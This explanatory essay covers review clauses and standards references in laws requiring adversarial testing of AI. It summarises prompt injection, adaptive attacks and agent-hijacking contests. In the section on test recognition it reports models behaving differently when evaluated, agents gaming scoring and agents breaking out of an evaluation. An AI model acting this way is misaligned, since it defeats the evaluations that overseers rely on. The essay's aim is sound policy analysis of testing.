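# Periodic review clauses in the regulation of adversarial testing and technical standards

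## What is adversarial testing, and what does a review clause do?

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to fail, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Armies and computer security teams have done it for decades. Some governments now require it of companies that build artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it of developers of the most capable general-purpose models. People keep inventing new ways to attack AI systems, so a test that a law specifies in detail will miss more of them over time. One remedy is a review clause, which obliges a named body to re-examine a rule or method by a set date or at regular intervals.

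### Attacking a chatbot on purpose

If a chatbot must refuse to help anyone make a poison, the simplest way to check that it does is with a benchmark. A tester writes a fixed list of dangerous requests, sends them to the chatbot and counts the harmful answers. Because every model gets the same list, their scores can be compared. This is already a form of adversarial testing, though a rather mechanical one.

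Red teaming is adversarial testing by a team that plays the attacker and chooses its own methods. When a model refuses a request, a red teamer tries another approach instead of moving to the next request on a list. She might pose as a toxicologist with a legitimate need or bury the question in a long, confusing document. Andrew Eichen describes both as ordinary practice in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If an approach partly works, she develops it further. The name comes from war games. According to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it used red teams to test classified systems.

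People now use the term "red teaming" loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it broadly, as a systematic search by dedicated individuals or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential misuse. Much of the work is also automated, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams for mostly probing a finished model, whereas red teams originally questioned a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it. A law that requires "red teaming" without defining it could therefore cover anything from an overnight script to months of work by outside experts.

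How much does a clean result prove? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked this out for a fixed list. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 dangerous requests or to only 1 in 200. If it refuses all $n$ requests on the list, the tester should multiply the odds of the worse rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

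where $p_u$ is the worse rate and $p_s$ the better one. With 520 requests, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, those odds shrink about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. But if the rates in question are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean sheet multiplies the odds by 0.77, and the tester has learned very little. (The calculation treats the requests as roughly independent trials.)

Skilled attackers can do much better per attempt. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten. If that campaign fails once, it gives as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 benchmark requests that all fail to break the model, at the lower pair of rates. The rates are illustrative, not measured. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often gives no evidence of safety when it fails, however high its success rate.

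*ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, observes that red-team methods are good at finding vulnerabilities but often lack standard scoring and repeatable comparison. A regulator with red-team reports from two companies may therefore be unable to tell which model held up better.

### What an attack taxonomy is for

A team with complete freedom can also spend all its time on attacks it already knows. Testers can guard against this by using an attack taxonomy, a published classification of known kinds of attack, to decide what a test must cover. For an AI system, the classes might include prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model will read), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). The team works through the classes and records any that it skipped. Security testers have a similar framework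 called MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues how intruders behave, and Majumdar and colleagues think AI testers could use it to structure and automate a large part of their work. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI.

The taxonomy matters to whoever reads the results, too. "We found no weaknesses" means little until the reader knows where the team looked.

Regulators can also issue a prioritised list of dangerous outcomes and leave independent testers to find ways of producing them, as Eichen describes. Lists of outcomes probably go out of date slowly, since a recipe for poison will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Lists of attacks go out of date sooner because they can include only attacks that somebody has already discovered, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* still describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new kinds.

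### Who can change which rule

Someone must specify what the test has to cover, and there are roughly four places to do it. The time spans below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary a good deal between countries.

| Layer | Who can change it | Usual time to change | What it might hold for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Months to years | A duty to carry out adversarial testing |
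| Regulation | A minister or agency, within powers the statute grants | Months to a few years | Which chatbots, how often, what to report |
| Technical standard | A standards body or agency | Often two or three years for a formal standard, less for agency guidance | The test procedure and the attack taxonomy |
| Company procedure | The company | Days | This week's prompts |

A technical standard is a document from a standards body or agency that sets out how to do or measure something. It is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. British lawyers use the term "secondary legislation" for orders, regulations and rules made under an Act of Parliament.

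Legislation, agency regulation and technical standards can't be ranked simply by how quickly they change. Legislatures can move very fast in an emergency. Bills normally take months, but the UK's Coronavirus Bill became law in about four days and Scotland's passed in one (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*). Standards committees work by consensus and can take longer than an agency needs to amend its own regulation. But a US agency must still follow the proper administrative procedure to revise a rule, which takes staff away from other work (Bennear and Wiener, 2021, *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*).

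Whoever drafts a review clause has to ask whether the reviewer can change what it reviews. An agency can rewrite its own regulation but can only recommend changes to a statute.

### The five parts of a review clause

A complete review clause specifies who conducts the review, what they review, when, on what evidence, and what must happen afterward. The UK's Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 is a good example because it sets out a standard form. Under the Act, ministers who make regulations that affect business must either include a review provision or publish a statement that one would not be appropriate.

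The minister is responsible for the review, which usually means that the department that wrote the rule carries it out. The review covers the "regulatory provision", meaning the requirements themselves and the arrangements for enforcing them. The first report must appear within five years of the regulation taking effect, and later ones at intervals of no more than five years. The UK government's *Statutory Guidance under s.31 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act* (2023) specifies that the review must be completed and published by the deadline, not just started. A clause that only requires a review to begin by a certain date can leave the old rule in place for years while the review goes on.

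The Act gives less guidance on evidence. The report must set out what the regulation was meant to achieve, how far it has achieved it, whether the aim is still appropriate and whether a lighter rule would do, but the Act leaves the minister to find the data. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act gives reviewers a list of factors to consider. The list, which Bennear and Wiener reproduce, includes public complaints and comments, overlap with other rules, and the degree to which technology or economic conditions have changed. That Act covers only rules with a significant economic effect on many small organisations, and it sets a ten-year limit for the first review but no interval for later ones. For a test of AI systems, change in technology is the obvious factor to keep, and records of real incidents, newly published attacks and the results of earlier tests would be worth adding.

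Evidence of that kind has to accumulate before the review starts. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) treats monitoring, the continuous collection of data on how a measure is working, as the source of information for later evaluations. The European Court of Auditors examined 102 pieces of EU legislation for *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) and found that 29 had no clause requiring member states to monitor anything.

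After a review, the British Act requires only a published report. A minister may report that a regulation has failed and leave it unchanged.

The EU institutions have no agreed definition of a review clause. The Court of Auditors found clauses that called for a "review", a "review of the functioning and effectiveness" or a "report on the implementation and impact", with no common understanding of what each should produce. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024) uses a broad definition that includes monitoring and reporting duties. By that definition, 178 of the 240 EU acts adopted by the ordinary legislative procedure between January 2022 and September 2024 contained a review clause. A review clause does not always require periodic review. Of the 178 acts, 64 required only one review, 54 required repeated reviews, and 60 combined the two.

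### One clause in three versions

The part about what must follow is where clauses that look alike come apart. Suppose a statute requires chatbot developers to carry out adversarial testing, and an annex to it, Annex A, lists the test methods, which an agency has power to amend. Here is an invented clause that creates a duty to review:

> By 1 March 2029, and every two years after that, the Agency must review the methods in Annex A against reported incidents and newly published attacks, and must publish its findings.

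With one more sentence it creates a duty to revise:

> By 1 March 2029, and every two years after that, the Agency must review the methods in Annex A against reported incidents and newly published attacks, and publish its findings. Within nine months of publishing its findings, the Agency must amend Annex A to cover any significant attack that it found missing.

A sunset clause is a provision under which a rule lapses on a date unless somebody renews it:

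> Annex A expires on 1 March 2029 unless the Agency has by then reviewed the Annex's methods against reported incidents and newly published attacks, and has renewed the Annex by order.

If the Agency discovers a serious new attack that Annex A misses, publishes that finding and then does nothing, the result depends on the type of clause. Under the duty to review, it has complied, and developers keep using the old test. Under the duty to revise, it is breaking the law and somebody may be able to take it to court, but the old test still applies in the meantime. An agency short of staff could more easily avoid the duty to revise by finding that nothing *significant* is missing. Under the sunset clause, Annex A expires on 1 March 2029, and developers would still have a general duty to test but no official method.

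The sunset clause forces a decision, then, but it does not force an improvement. The Agency could renew Annex A without changing a word.

Sunset clauses vary in what they end and who can extend it. Section 224 of the US Patriot Act set 31 December 2005 as the expiry date for a group of surveillance powers, but Congress reauthorised the Act several times in the following years, after what Molloy and colleagues call very limited evaluation. Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 let certain powers lapse unless both houses of Parliament voted to extend them. In Australia, legislative instruments expire after ten years unless they are exempt or the government defers the date, and the Office of Impact Analysis' *Sunsetting legislative instruments* records that thousands began to expire from April 2015. In Texas, sunset clauses apply to whole agencies. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There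 Goes the Sun* (2026) explains that a commission reviews each agency and makes recommendations, and the agency closes automatically if lawmakers fail to act on them. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, sunset dates in American states typically fall four to twelve years apart, and the process can end in renewal, renewal with changes, merger with another body or termination.

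Legislators sometimes treat expiry as a substitute for review. The British Act of 2015 does not require review of regulatory provisions that will lapse within five years.

Whether expiry makes sense depends largely on what expires. Molloy and colleagues write mainly about emergency powers, such as detention and lockdown. If the legislature does nothing, those powers lapse and people regain their ordinary freedoms, whereas people lose a protection when a safety test lapses. A drafter could avoid this gap by keeping the old methods in force until new ones are ready, but then the expiry date would do little to make anyone act.

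## Why do fixed adversarial tests of AI go out of date?

A duty to review test methods is worthwhile only if the methods go out of date within a few years. Methods for testing AI models do, and the two editions of NIST's attack taxonomy give a rough idea of how quickly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) catalogued the main attacks known as of January 2024. NIST published a revised edition under the same title in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), with new co-authors from the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

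### What changed in fifteen months

Both editions divide AI systems into predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They group attacks by the attacker's goal, such as disabling the system, making it malfunction or getting private information. For generative AI only, they add harmful use as a goal.

| Class of attack | January 2024 | March 2025 |
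|---|---|---|
| Attacks on predictive AI | Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks | The same classes, with new passages on real-world cases |
| Direct prompting (the user is the attacker) | Two aims: harmful output and private information | A third aim: misdirecting a model that can use tools |
| Indirect prompt injection (a third party plants text that the model reads) | Its own section | Its own section, with a longer list of techniques |
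| Supply chain | Malicious code in model files; poisoning | Separate parts on data poisoning and model poisoning; no part on code in model files |
| Harmful use | "Abuse" | "Misuse", with a new definition |
| Agents | One item in a list | Their own section |
| Index of attacks | None | An identifier for each attack |

The half on predictive AI hardly changed. Its main classes of attack are old. Researchers showed how to fool the classifiers in spam filters in 2004, and the first poisoning attacks date from 2006. A regulator who fixed its tests in January 2024 would have had little reason to revisit the one for spam filters in 2025, but several reasons to revisit the one for chatbots. A single review date for all AI systems therefore probably makes no sense.

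NIST's new AI attack taxonomy replaces the term "abuse" with "misuse" and changes the definition. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the taxonomy's lead author, Apostol Vassilev, explains that "misuse" covers a wider range of exploits and matches other standards. "Abuse" meant turning a system to the attacker's own ends, such as writing malicious code, whereas "misuse" means getting round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. Getting malicious code out of a model with no restrictions therefore seems to fit the old definition but not the new one. A law that borrowed the definition would treat the least protected models differently depending on which edition it cited.

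A revision can also remove material. The 2024 edition warned about malicious code hidden in the files that developers use to share models. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues omit this warning, covering only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaving other software flaws to ordinary cybersecurity. This is a reasonable way to classify attacks, but a tester who uses the list as a checklist would stop checking those files unless another standard required it.

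Agents are programs that prompt a model repeatedly and let it act through tools such as a web browser. Coverage of them grew from one item in a list to a section of about half a page, which describes security research on agents as "still in its early stages". That section is probably now the most out of date. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on threats specific to agents and on how those threats might change over time.

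The index may matter most to anyone drafting a rule. It gives attacks identifiers, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. Vassilev (2025) argues in the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that these identifiers let other documents refer to a single attack and help companies build products that check compliance.

### The annual update that has not come

In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues foresaw a need for regular updates. In the 2025 edition, NIST says more loosely that it intends to update the report as new developments emerge, but on the day of publication it announced that it planned to do so annually. Vassilev's slides include the words "Maintained annually" and a placeholder for the next edition.

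In November 2026, NIST's catalogue still listed the March 2025 edition of the report by Vassilev and colleagues as current, twenty months after its publication. The catalogue entry also records an error on the first page of the new index. NIST noticed the error in June 2025 and put off correcting it until "a future update or revision".

Nobody broke a rule, because NIST's guidance and its timetable are both voluntary. The timetable has a responsible body and an approximate interval but none of the other parts of a review clause. Even a capable agency that had publicly committed to yearly updates missed one, and no one could require it to keep to its schedule.

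The field did not wait. The 2024 edition counted more than 5,000 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 and 2022. The 2025 edition counted more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024. That works out at roughly 210 papers a month in the first two years and 340 a month after that. (These are counts of search results, so they are crude, and few of those papers will have introduced a new class of attack.)

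Testers also use two other lists, which handle versions differently. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The first version came out in August 2023 and the 2025 edition in November 2024. Prompt injection topped both, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes it as a recurring cause of real incidents during 2025. OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. "LLM02" meant careless handling of a model's output in 2023 and means disclosure of sensitive information in the 2025 edition. If a contract requires a test for "LLM02" without giving a year, its meaning changed when the new edition came out.

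MITRE maintains ATLAS, an AI counterpart to its ATT&CK catalogue. It gives each technique a lasting identifier and publishes numbered releases, sometimes several a year, as it adds techniques and real cases. ATLAS is therefore likely to be more current than a list published in editions, but "tested against ATLAS" means little without the release number.

### Attacks that the test does not contain

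Suppose a regulator tests a chatbot by having a user ask it for forbidden things. The company then turns the chatbot into an agent that reads web pages and email. An attacker can now plant instructions for the agent in a web page, and the user, who has asked for nothing wrong, may never find out. The old test would not detect this weakness because it contains no such attack.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports the results of a contest held by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models while keeping the user unaware. Every model failed at least once, so the weakness was general, but successful attacks may still have been rare. The average model faced about 21,000 attempts, so even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would probably have produced at least one failure.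 NIST, whose AI centre helped to analyse the data, regards such contests as a better measure of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. The organisers plan to refresh their benchmark every quarter.

A test can also miss new attacks within a class that it covers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined a published defence called MetaSecAlign. Only 2% of attacks had got past it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks on agents, but 96% did when an automated search optimised them against that particular defence. Both tests would count as "prompt injection" on a checklist, so a taxonomy can keep testers from forgetting a class of attack without keeping the attacks in that class up to date.

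An attack is adaptive when the attacker adjusts it to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences under fixed and adaptive attack. Few attacks succeeded against the strongest defences, including MetaSecAlign, on 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time on a set of 40. Running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources, so the researchers picked those 40 cases for their vulnerability. The 50.0% figure therefore does not estimate the risk in ordinary use.

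Red-team results are also hard to compare. The same defence failed 96% of the time in one of the two papers and at most half the time in the other, but the papers used different set-ups and attacks.

Vassilev has proved that no finite set of guardrails, the constraints that stop a model from producing prohibited output, can withstand every possible prompt. NIST announced the proof in June 2026. Some prompt will always get through, so passing a fixed list of tests, however long, never shows that a model is unbreakable. The proof does not show how to find such a prompt, which may be very hard. Vassilev advises keeping red teams at work and updating the guardrails until a new exploit costs more to find than attackers can afford. On that view, a test should measure how much effort it takes to break a model, which a count of passes on a fixed list does not do.

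### Tuning to the known items

Once a test is public, developers can train against it. They often should, because learning to resist a known attack makes a model safer. But the score then improves faster than the property the test is meant to measure, much as cars came to perform better in the official emissions test than on the road.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that well-known attacks in fixed form succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. The researchers infer that safety training has largely closed the holes these attacks exploit. This is an inference from outside, but it is the simplest explanation of the pattern. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.

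Anthropic then issued a point release, a minor update of the model, and the adaptive rate rose to 8.19%. The rate for the cheapest kind of adaptive attack in the study rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. So a test result can go out of date because the model has changed, even if the test has not. According to the study, much of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from refusing to engage at all, and a model that refuses more is not necessarily harder to break.

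NIST had found the same gap in January 2025. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than the previous version did. When testers wrote new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the attack success rate rose sharply.

Tests of ability also go out of date. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

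Adversarial tests are only partly comparable to mathematics tests. High scores on a mathematics test reflect, at least in large part, real skill at mathematics, and when scores approach 100%, the test clearly has nothing left to measure. As an adversarial test goes out of date, the attack success rate falls towards zero, which looks like good news. A regulator who sees a rate of 0.2% cannot tell from that number alone whether the model is robust or the attacks are outdated.

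One remedy is to keep the test items secret. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, meaning data withheld from the models' developers. This should make it harder to tune models to particular items. But secrecy doesn't help with new kinds of attack, and outsiders have to trust a test they can't inspect.

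### Models that recognise a test

A secret test can still fail if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and people did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

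Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at the task. People can also pick out the tests easily, so many tests must look artificial.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that two OpenAI models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, less often when they believed they were being evaluated. A model may therefore get a clean result partly because it recognised the test.

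Agents can also spoil a test by trying to game its scoring. NIST's AI centre has published examples of agents using their tools to cheat in its own evaluations. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and the independent evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Replacing test items helps less when a model can recognize that it is being tested than when it has been tuned to the old items. A model may spot new questions in the old format just as easily, so a reviewer would also have to ask whether the test resembles ordinary use. The review clause would need to include that question, because a duty to review "the list of attacks" would not cover it.

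### What an old test is still good for

Old attacks can keep working after they are published. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues cite evaluations suggesting that leading models remained vulnerable to many of the techniques they list, some of which were already in the 2024 edition. Developers also differ in how much they invest in defence. NIST's AI centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them more susceptible to hijacking and to attempts to bypass their safeguards than leading American models. An old test may therefore still identify a developer that has neglected defence, even if it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

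This is a good reason to keep old tests, but not to rely on them alone. If a model fails an attack that has been public for three years, the regulator learns something important about the model and probably about the company, whereas a pass shows only that the company keeps up with published research. The MetaSecAlign defence passed its old test almost perfectly.

Old test items also make it possible to compare models from different years. If a reviewer replaces the whole test, a change in the score could come from the models or from the questions, so nobody can say whether this year's models are safer than last year's. Keeping a fixed core and adding new attacks avoids that problem, but the test then grows with every review.

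The jump from 2.72% to 8.19% came with a point release, and nothing in the study suggests that the fixed attacks would have caught it. A company that saved resources by running only fixed cases on point releases, and kept adaptive attacks for larger changes, might therefore have missed the jump.

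## How can a law require testing without fixing the method?

Legislators who want a test to keep up with new attacks can leave the method out of the statute. The main ways to do this are to require developers to use the best current methods, refer to a technical standard, give an agency power to amend the list of attacks, or schedule a review. Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, combine these techniques.

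Suppose a statute requires chatbot developers to test every new release against a list of attacks. On 1 March 2027 a researcher publishes a new class of attack, in which one company's agent corrupts another's while the two haggle over a price. The list does not include it. If the list is part of the statute and nobody else has power to change it, developers have to test for the new attack only after the legislature passes an amendment. The four techniques lead to other dates. (The dates below are invented, but plausible.)

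### Requiring the state of the art

A state-of-the-art clause is a duty to use the best current methods, without naming them. The statute drops its list and might read:

> Developers must test each release against attacks that reflect the state of the art.

No official has to do anything on 1 March 2027. Each developer must notice the paper, judge whether the new attack now belongs in a competent test, and add it if so. If a developer leaves the attack out, the regulator can bring a case, and a court will decide, probably with help from expert witnesses, whether the test was good enough at the time.

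The duty therefore has no definite starting date, and when it begins depends heavily on the statute's wording. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court compared three phrases in a 1978 ruling on a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. If a statute refers to the "generally accepted rules of technology", a method counts once most practitioners accept it, which might take until 2029 for the new attack. A method can belong to the "state of the art" before most practitioners adopt it, so developers might have to test for the new attack from early 2028, when the leading laboratories do. The "state of science and technology" requires whatever the latest scientific knowledge calls for, so the duty might begin within weeks of the paper.

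The Kalkar court upheld the vague wording of the German nuclear statute, reasoning that a rigid safety rule would hold back technical progress and protect people less well. But a small developer may not know what such wording requires, and the people who know the state of the art best work for the largest developers.

An agency can help by publishing guidance on what it currently expects. Bremer's study of how American agencies use private standards, *Incorporation by Reference* (2013), advises against relying on guidance to keep rules current. An agency may struggle to penalise a company that ignores guidance unless the company has also broken the underlying rule. Guidance can also become binding in practice without the public having had a chance to comment on it.

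### Referring to a technical standard

The statute or regulation can instead refer to a list that a standards body maintains. A dated reference names one fixed edition, such as "Standard 900:2026". An undated reference, such as "Standard 900", means whatever edition is current.

After 1 March 2027 somebody has to persuade the standards committee to take up the new attack. The members draft a text, circulate it and vote. Suppose they work quickly and publish a new edition on 1 September 2028. With an undated reference, developers must test for the new attack from that day, or from any later date the edition sets, even though no official has approved the change.

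With a dated reference, the old edition still applies on 1 September, and the agency has to amend its regulation to adopt the new one. The quickest American route is probably a direct final rule, which an agency publishes without proposing it first. Bremer explains that the Federal Aviation Administration's version takes effect on a stated date unless somebody files an adverse comment, generally within 60 days.

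In the example, the agency compares the two editions in September and then asks the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, to approve the new reference. The Office must answer within 20 working days of a complete request, according to the eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?* (2014), part of the online federal code. The agency publishes its rule on 1 November, receives no objections, confirms the rule in mid-January and applies it from 1 February 2029. The dated reference has delayed the switch to the new edition by five months.

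This process can take longer if someone files an adverse comment, which explains why the rule would be inappropriate, ineffective or unacceptable without a change. A developer facing a new round of tests can probably write one. The agency may then have to withdraw the rule and start again with an ordinary proposal, which could easily take another year. Direct final rules suit uncontroversial updates, and a requirement to test against a new attack may be controversial.

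The EU uses harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a product which meets such a standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. A new edition confers this presumption only after the Commission has cited it, so the reference works much like a dated one. The standard remains optional, because a developer may prove compliance in some other way. In the example, the standard never makes the new attack strictly compulsory, but developers who rely on the old edition lose the presumption on the day the Commission withdraws that edition's citation.

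### Giving an agency power to amend the list

A statute can impose the duty to test, list the methods in an annex, and let an agency or the European Commission change the annex. In the EU, the Commission usually does this through a delegated act, which lets it amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law without a new full legislative procedure.

Suppose the Commission reads the paper on 1 March 2027 and starts work at once. It consults experts from the member states, publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback, and adopts the act on 1 September. The European Parliament and the Council then have, say, three months to object. If neither does, the Commission publishes the act, and testing with the new attack becomes compulsory shortly before Christmas 2027. An American agency would usually propose a rule, invite comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final version.

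This is the quickest of the official routes in the example, but only because the Commission started on the first day. The Commission does not have to use its power to amend, so if it is busy, or if developers persuade it to wait, the annex can stay unchanged indefinitely.

### Adding a review clause

A review clause can set a deadline for action under any of the other techniques. If the Agency in the invented clause that includes a duty to revise takes all the time it is allowed, testing with the new attack becomes compulsory on 1 December 2029, nine months after the review deadline and 33 months after the paper appeared. If the paper had appeared in January 2029, the wait could have been less than a year, provided the reviewers had time to consider it.

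The Agency may also amend before the review is due, so the clause sets a deadline. If the law uses a dated reference, the reviewer must compare the cited edition with the current one. If the reference is undated, there is no edition to replace, and the reviewer would have to judge whether the committee still produces a good list. Under a state-of-the-art clause, the reviewer could examine the guidance.

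| Technique | Who must act after 1 March 2027 | When the new attack becomes compulsory | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art clause | Each developer | No fixed date; perhaps early 2028 | The developer risks a penalty |
| Undated reference | The standards body | 1 September 2028 | The old list applies |
| Dated reference | The standards body, then the agency | 1 February 2029, if nobody objects | The old edition applies |
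| Power to amend the annex | The Commission or agency | Late December 2027, if it starts at once | The old list applies |
| Review clause with a duty to revise | The agency | 1 December 2029 at the latest | The agency breaks the law, and the old list applies |

The order of the dates depends on my example's assumptions about speed, and some of them would switch places if the agency were slow and the standards committee fast. None of these techniques by itself makes a developer retest a chatbot that is already on the market, so the statute has to require that separately.

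### Why American agencies cannot refer to "the latest edition"

Federal agencies can make a private standard binding by citing it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), such a reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, not later revisions. This rule is still in force and bars undated references in federal regulations. It does not govern federal statutes or state laws, where courts apply their own delegation limits.

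Bremer defends the rule on several grounds. People need to be able to find out what the law requires at any time. A good first edition does not guarantee a good second one, so the agency should judge each for itself. An automatic change also deprives the public of its chance to comment and may give governmental power to a private organisation.

If a law refers to an outside document, its requirements can change without any regulator deciding that they should, even when a public body writes the document. The 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy dropped the warning about malicious code hidden in model files. A regulation that required developers to test for "the attacks in the current NIST taxonomy" would then have stopped requiring that check.

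Supporters of undated references reply that dated ones also do harm. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has found that the standards it cites go out of date quickly and that employers struggle to comply once the old editions become hard to obtain. Products that meet the old edition may also disappear from the market.

Agencies have found ways to reduce the problem. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as effective. OSHA can record a trivial violation when an employer follows the newer edition instead of the cited one. These practices help companies that adopt newer editions, but they would not make a chatbot developer replace the 2026 tests, because it would still be complying with the cited edition.

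Another reply is that an agency can exercise its judgment while a standards committee is drafting a new edition. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, take part in the work of the body that writes business standards for the gas and electricity industries, so they know what is coming and can influence it. I think this answers the worry about neglect better than the worry about public comment, because a company outside the committee still has no official to complain to before the change takes effect.

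Congress has also made updates to a standard automatic unless an agency blocks them. Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a revised edition of the main American toy safety standard becomes mandatory 180 days after the standards body, ASTM, notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the Commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. In the worked example, such a clause would make the new attack compulsory about six months after the new edition was published, unless the agency objected. It would not shorten the committee's own eighteen months.

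### When private bodies write the rules

The constitutional objection to undated references goes back to 1936, when the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. Four years later the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

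The US Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions using quarterly expense projections from a private non-profit company. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It held that a private recommendation is lawful if it cannot take effect without the agency's approval, however readily the agency gives it, and declined to count how often the FCC had disagreed.

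This supports the use of dated references for adversarial testing. A committee can write the whole list of attacks, and the agency can adopt every edition unchanged, as long as the agency actually decides to adopt each one. A law that made each future edition binding without an agency decision would look more like the coal statute of 1936, especially if the committee consisted of large developers writing tests for their smaller rivals.

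The toy clause lies in between, because the agency's silence is enough. The FCC's rules also treated its contribution rate as approved after 14 days. But the Supreme Court stressed that by then the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the rate, and it did not decide whether silence alone would be enough.

The judgment is also relevant to the power to amend an annex. Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's power. The statute described universal service as an evolving level of service that the FCC must define periodically as technology advances. The challengers and the dissenting justices thought this let the FCC redefine its own programme. The majority saw the instruction to evolve as a direction from Congress, and noted that a law guaranteeing everyone a landline would have become obsolete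 long ago. The FCC's discretion also had limits, because it could fund only services that were essential, widely used and affordable.

An annex of attacks should pass that test if the statute tells the agency what kind of attack belongs on the list. A duty to review the list "periodically" should be acceptable too. Agencies face other limits, and a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that the Court kept its lenient test partly because it had already imposed them. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major importance. Adding one attack to a list is unlikely to raise such a question, but using the annex to bring a whole new industry under the testing duty might do so.

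### Delegation in European law

The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, which limits what delegated acts can do. The Commission could probably use one to add an attack to an annex, but not to decide for itself which companies must test.

An older limit applies to delegating powers to bodies outside the EU institutions. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged payments based on calculations by two private bodies in Brussels, which the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, had put in charge of a scrap metal scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could strictly supervise, not wide discretion. The Court later applied the principle less strictly to EU agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator keep a power to ban short selling because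 the law set precise conditions for its use.

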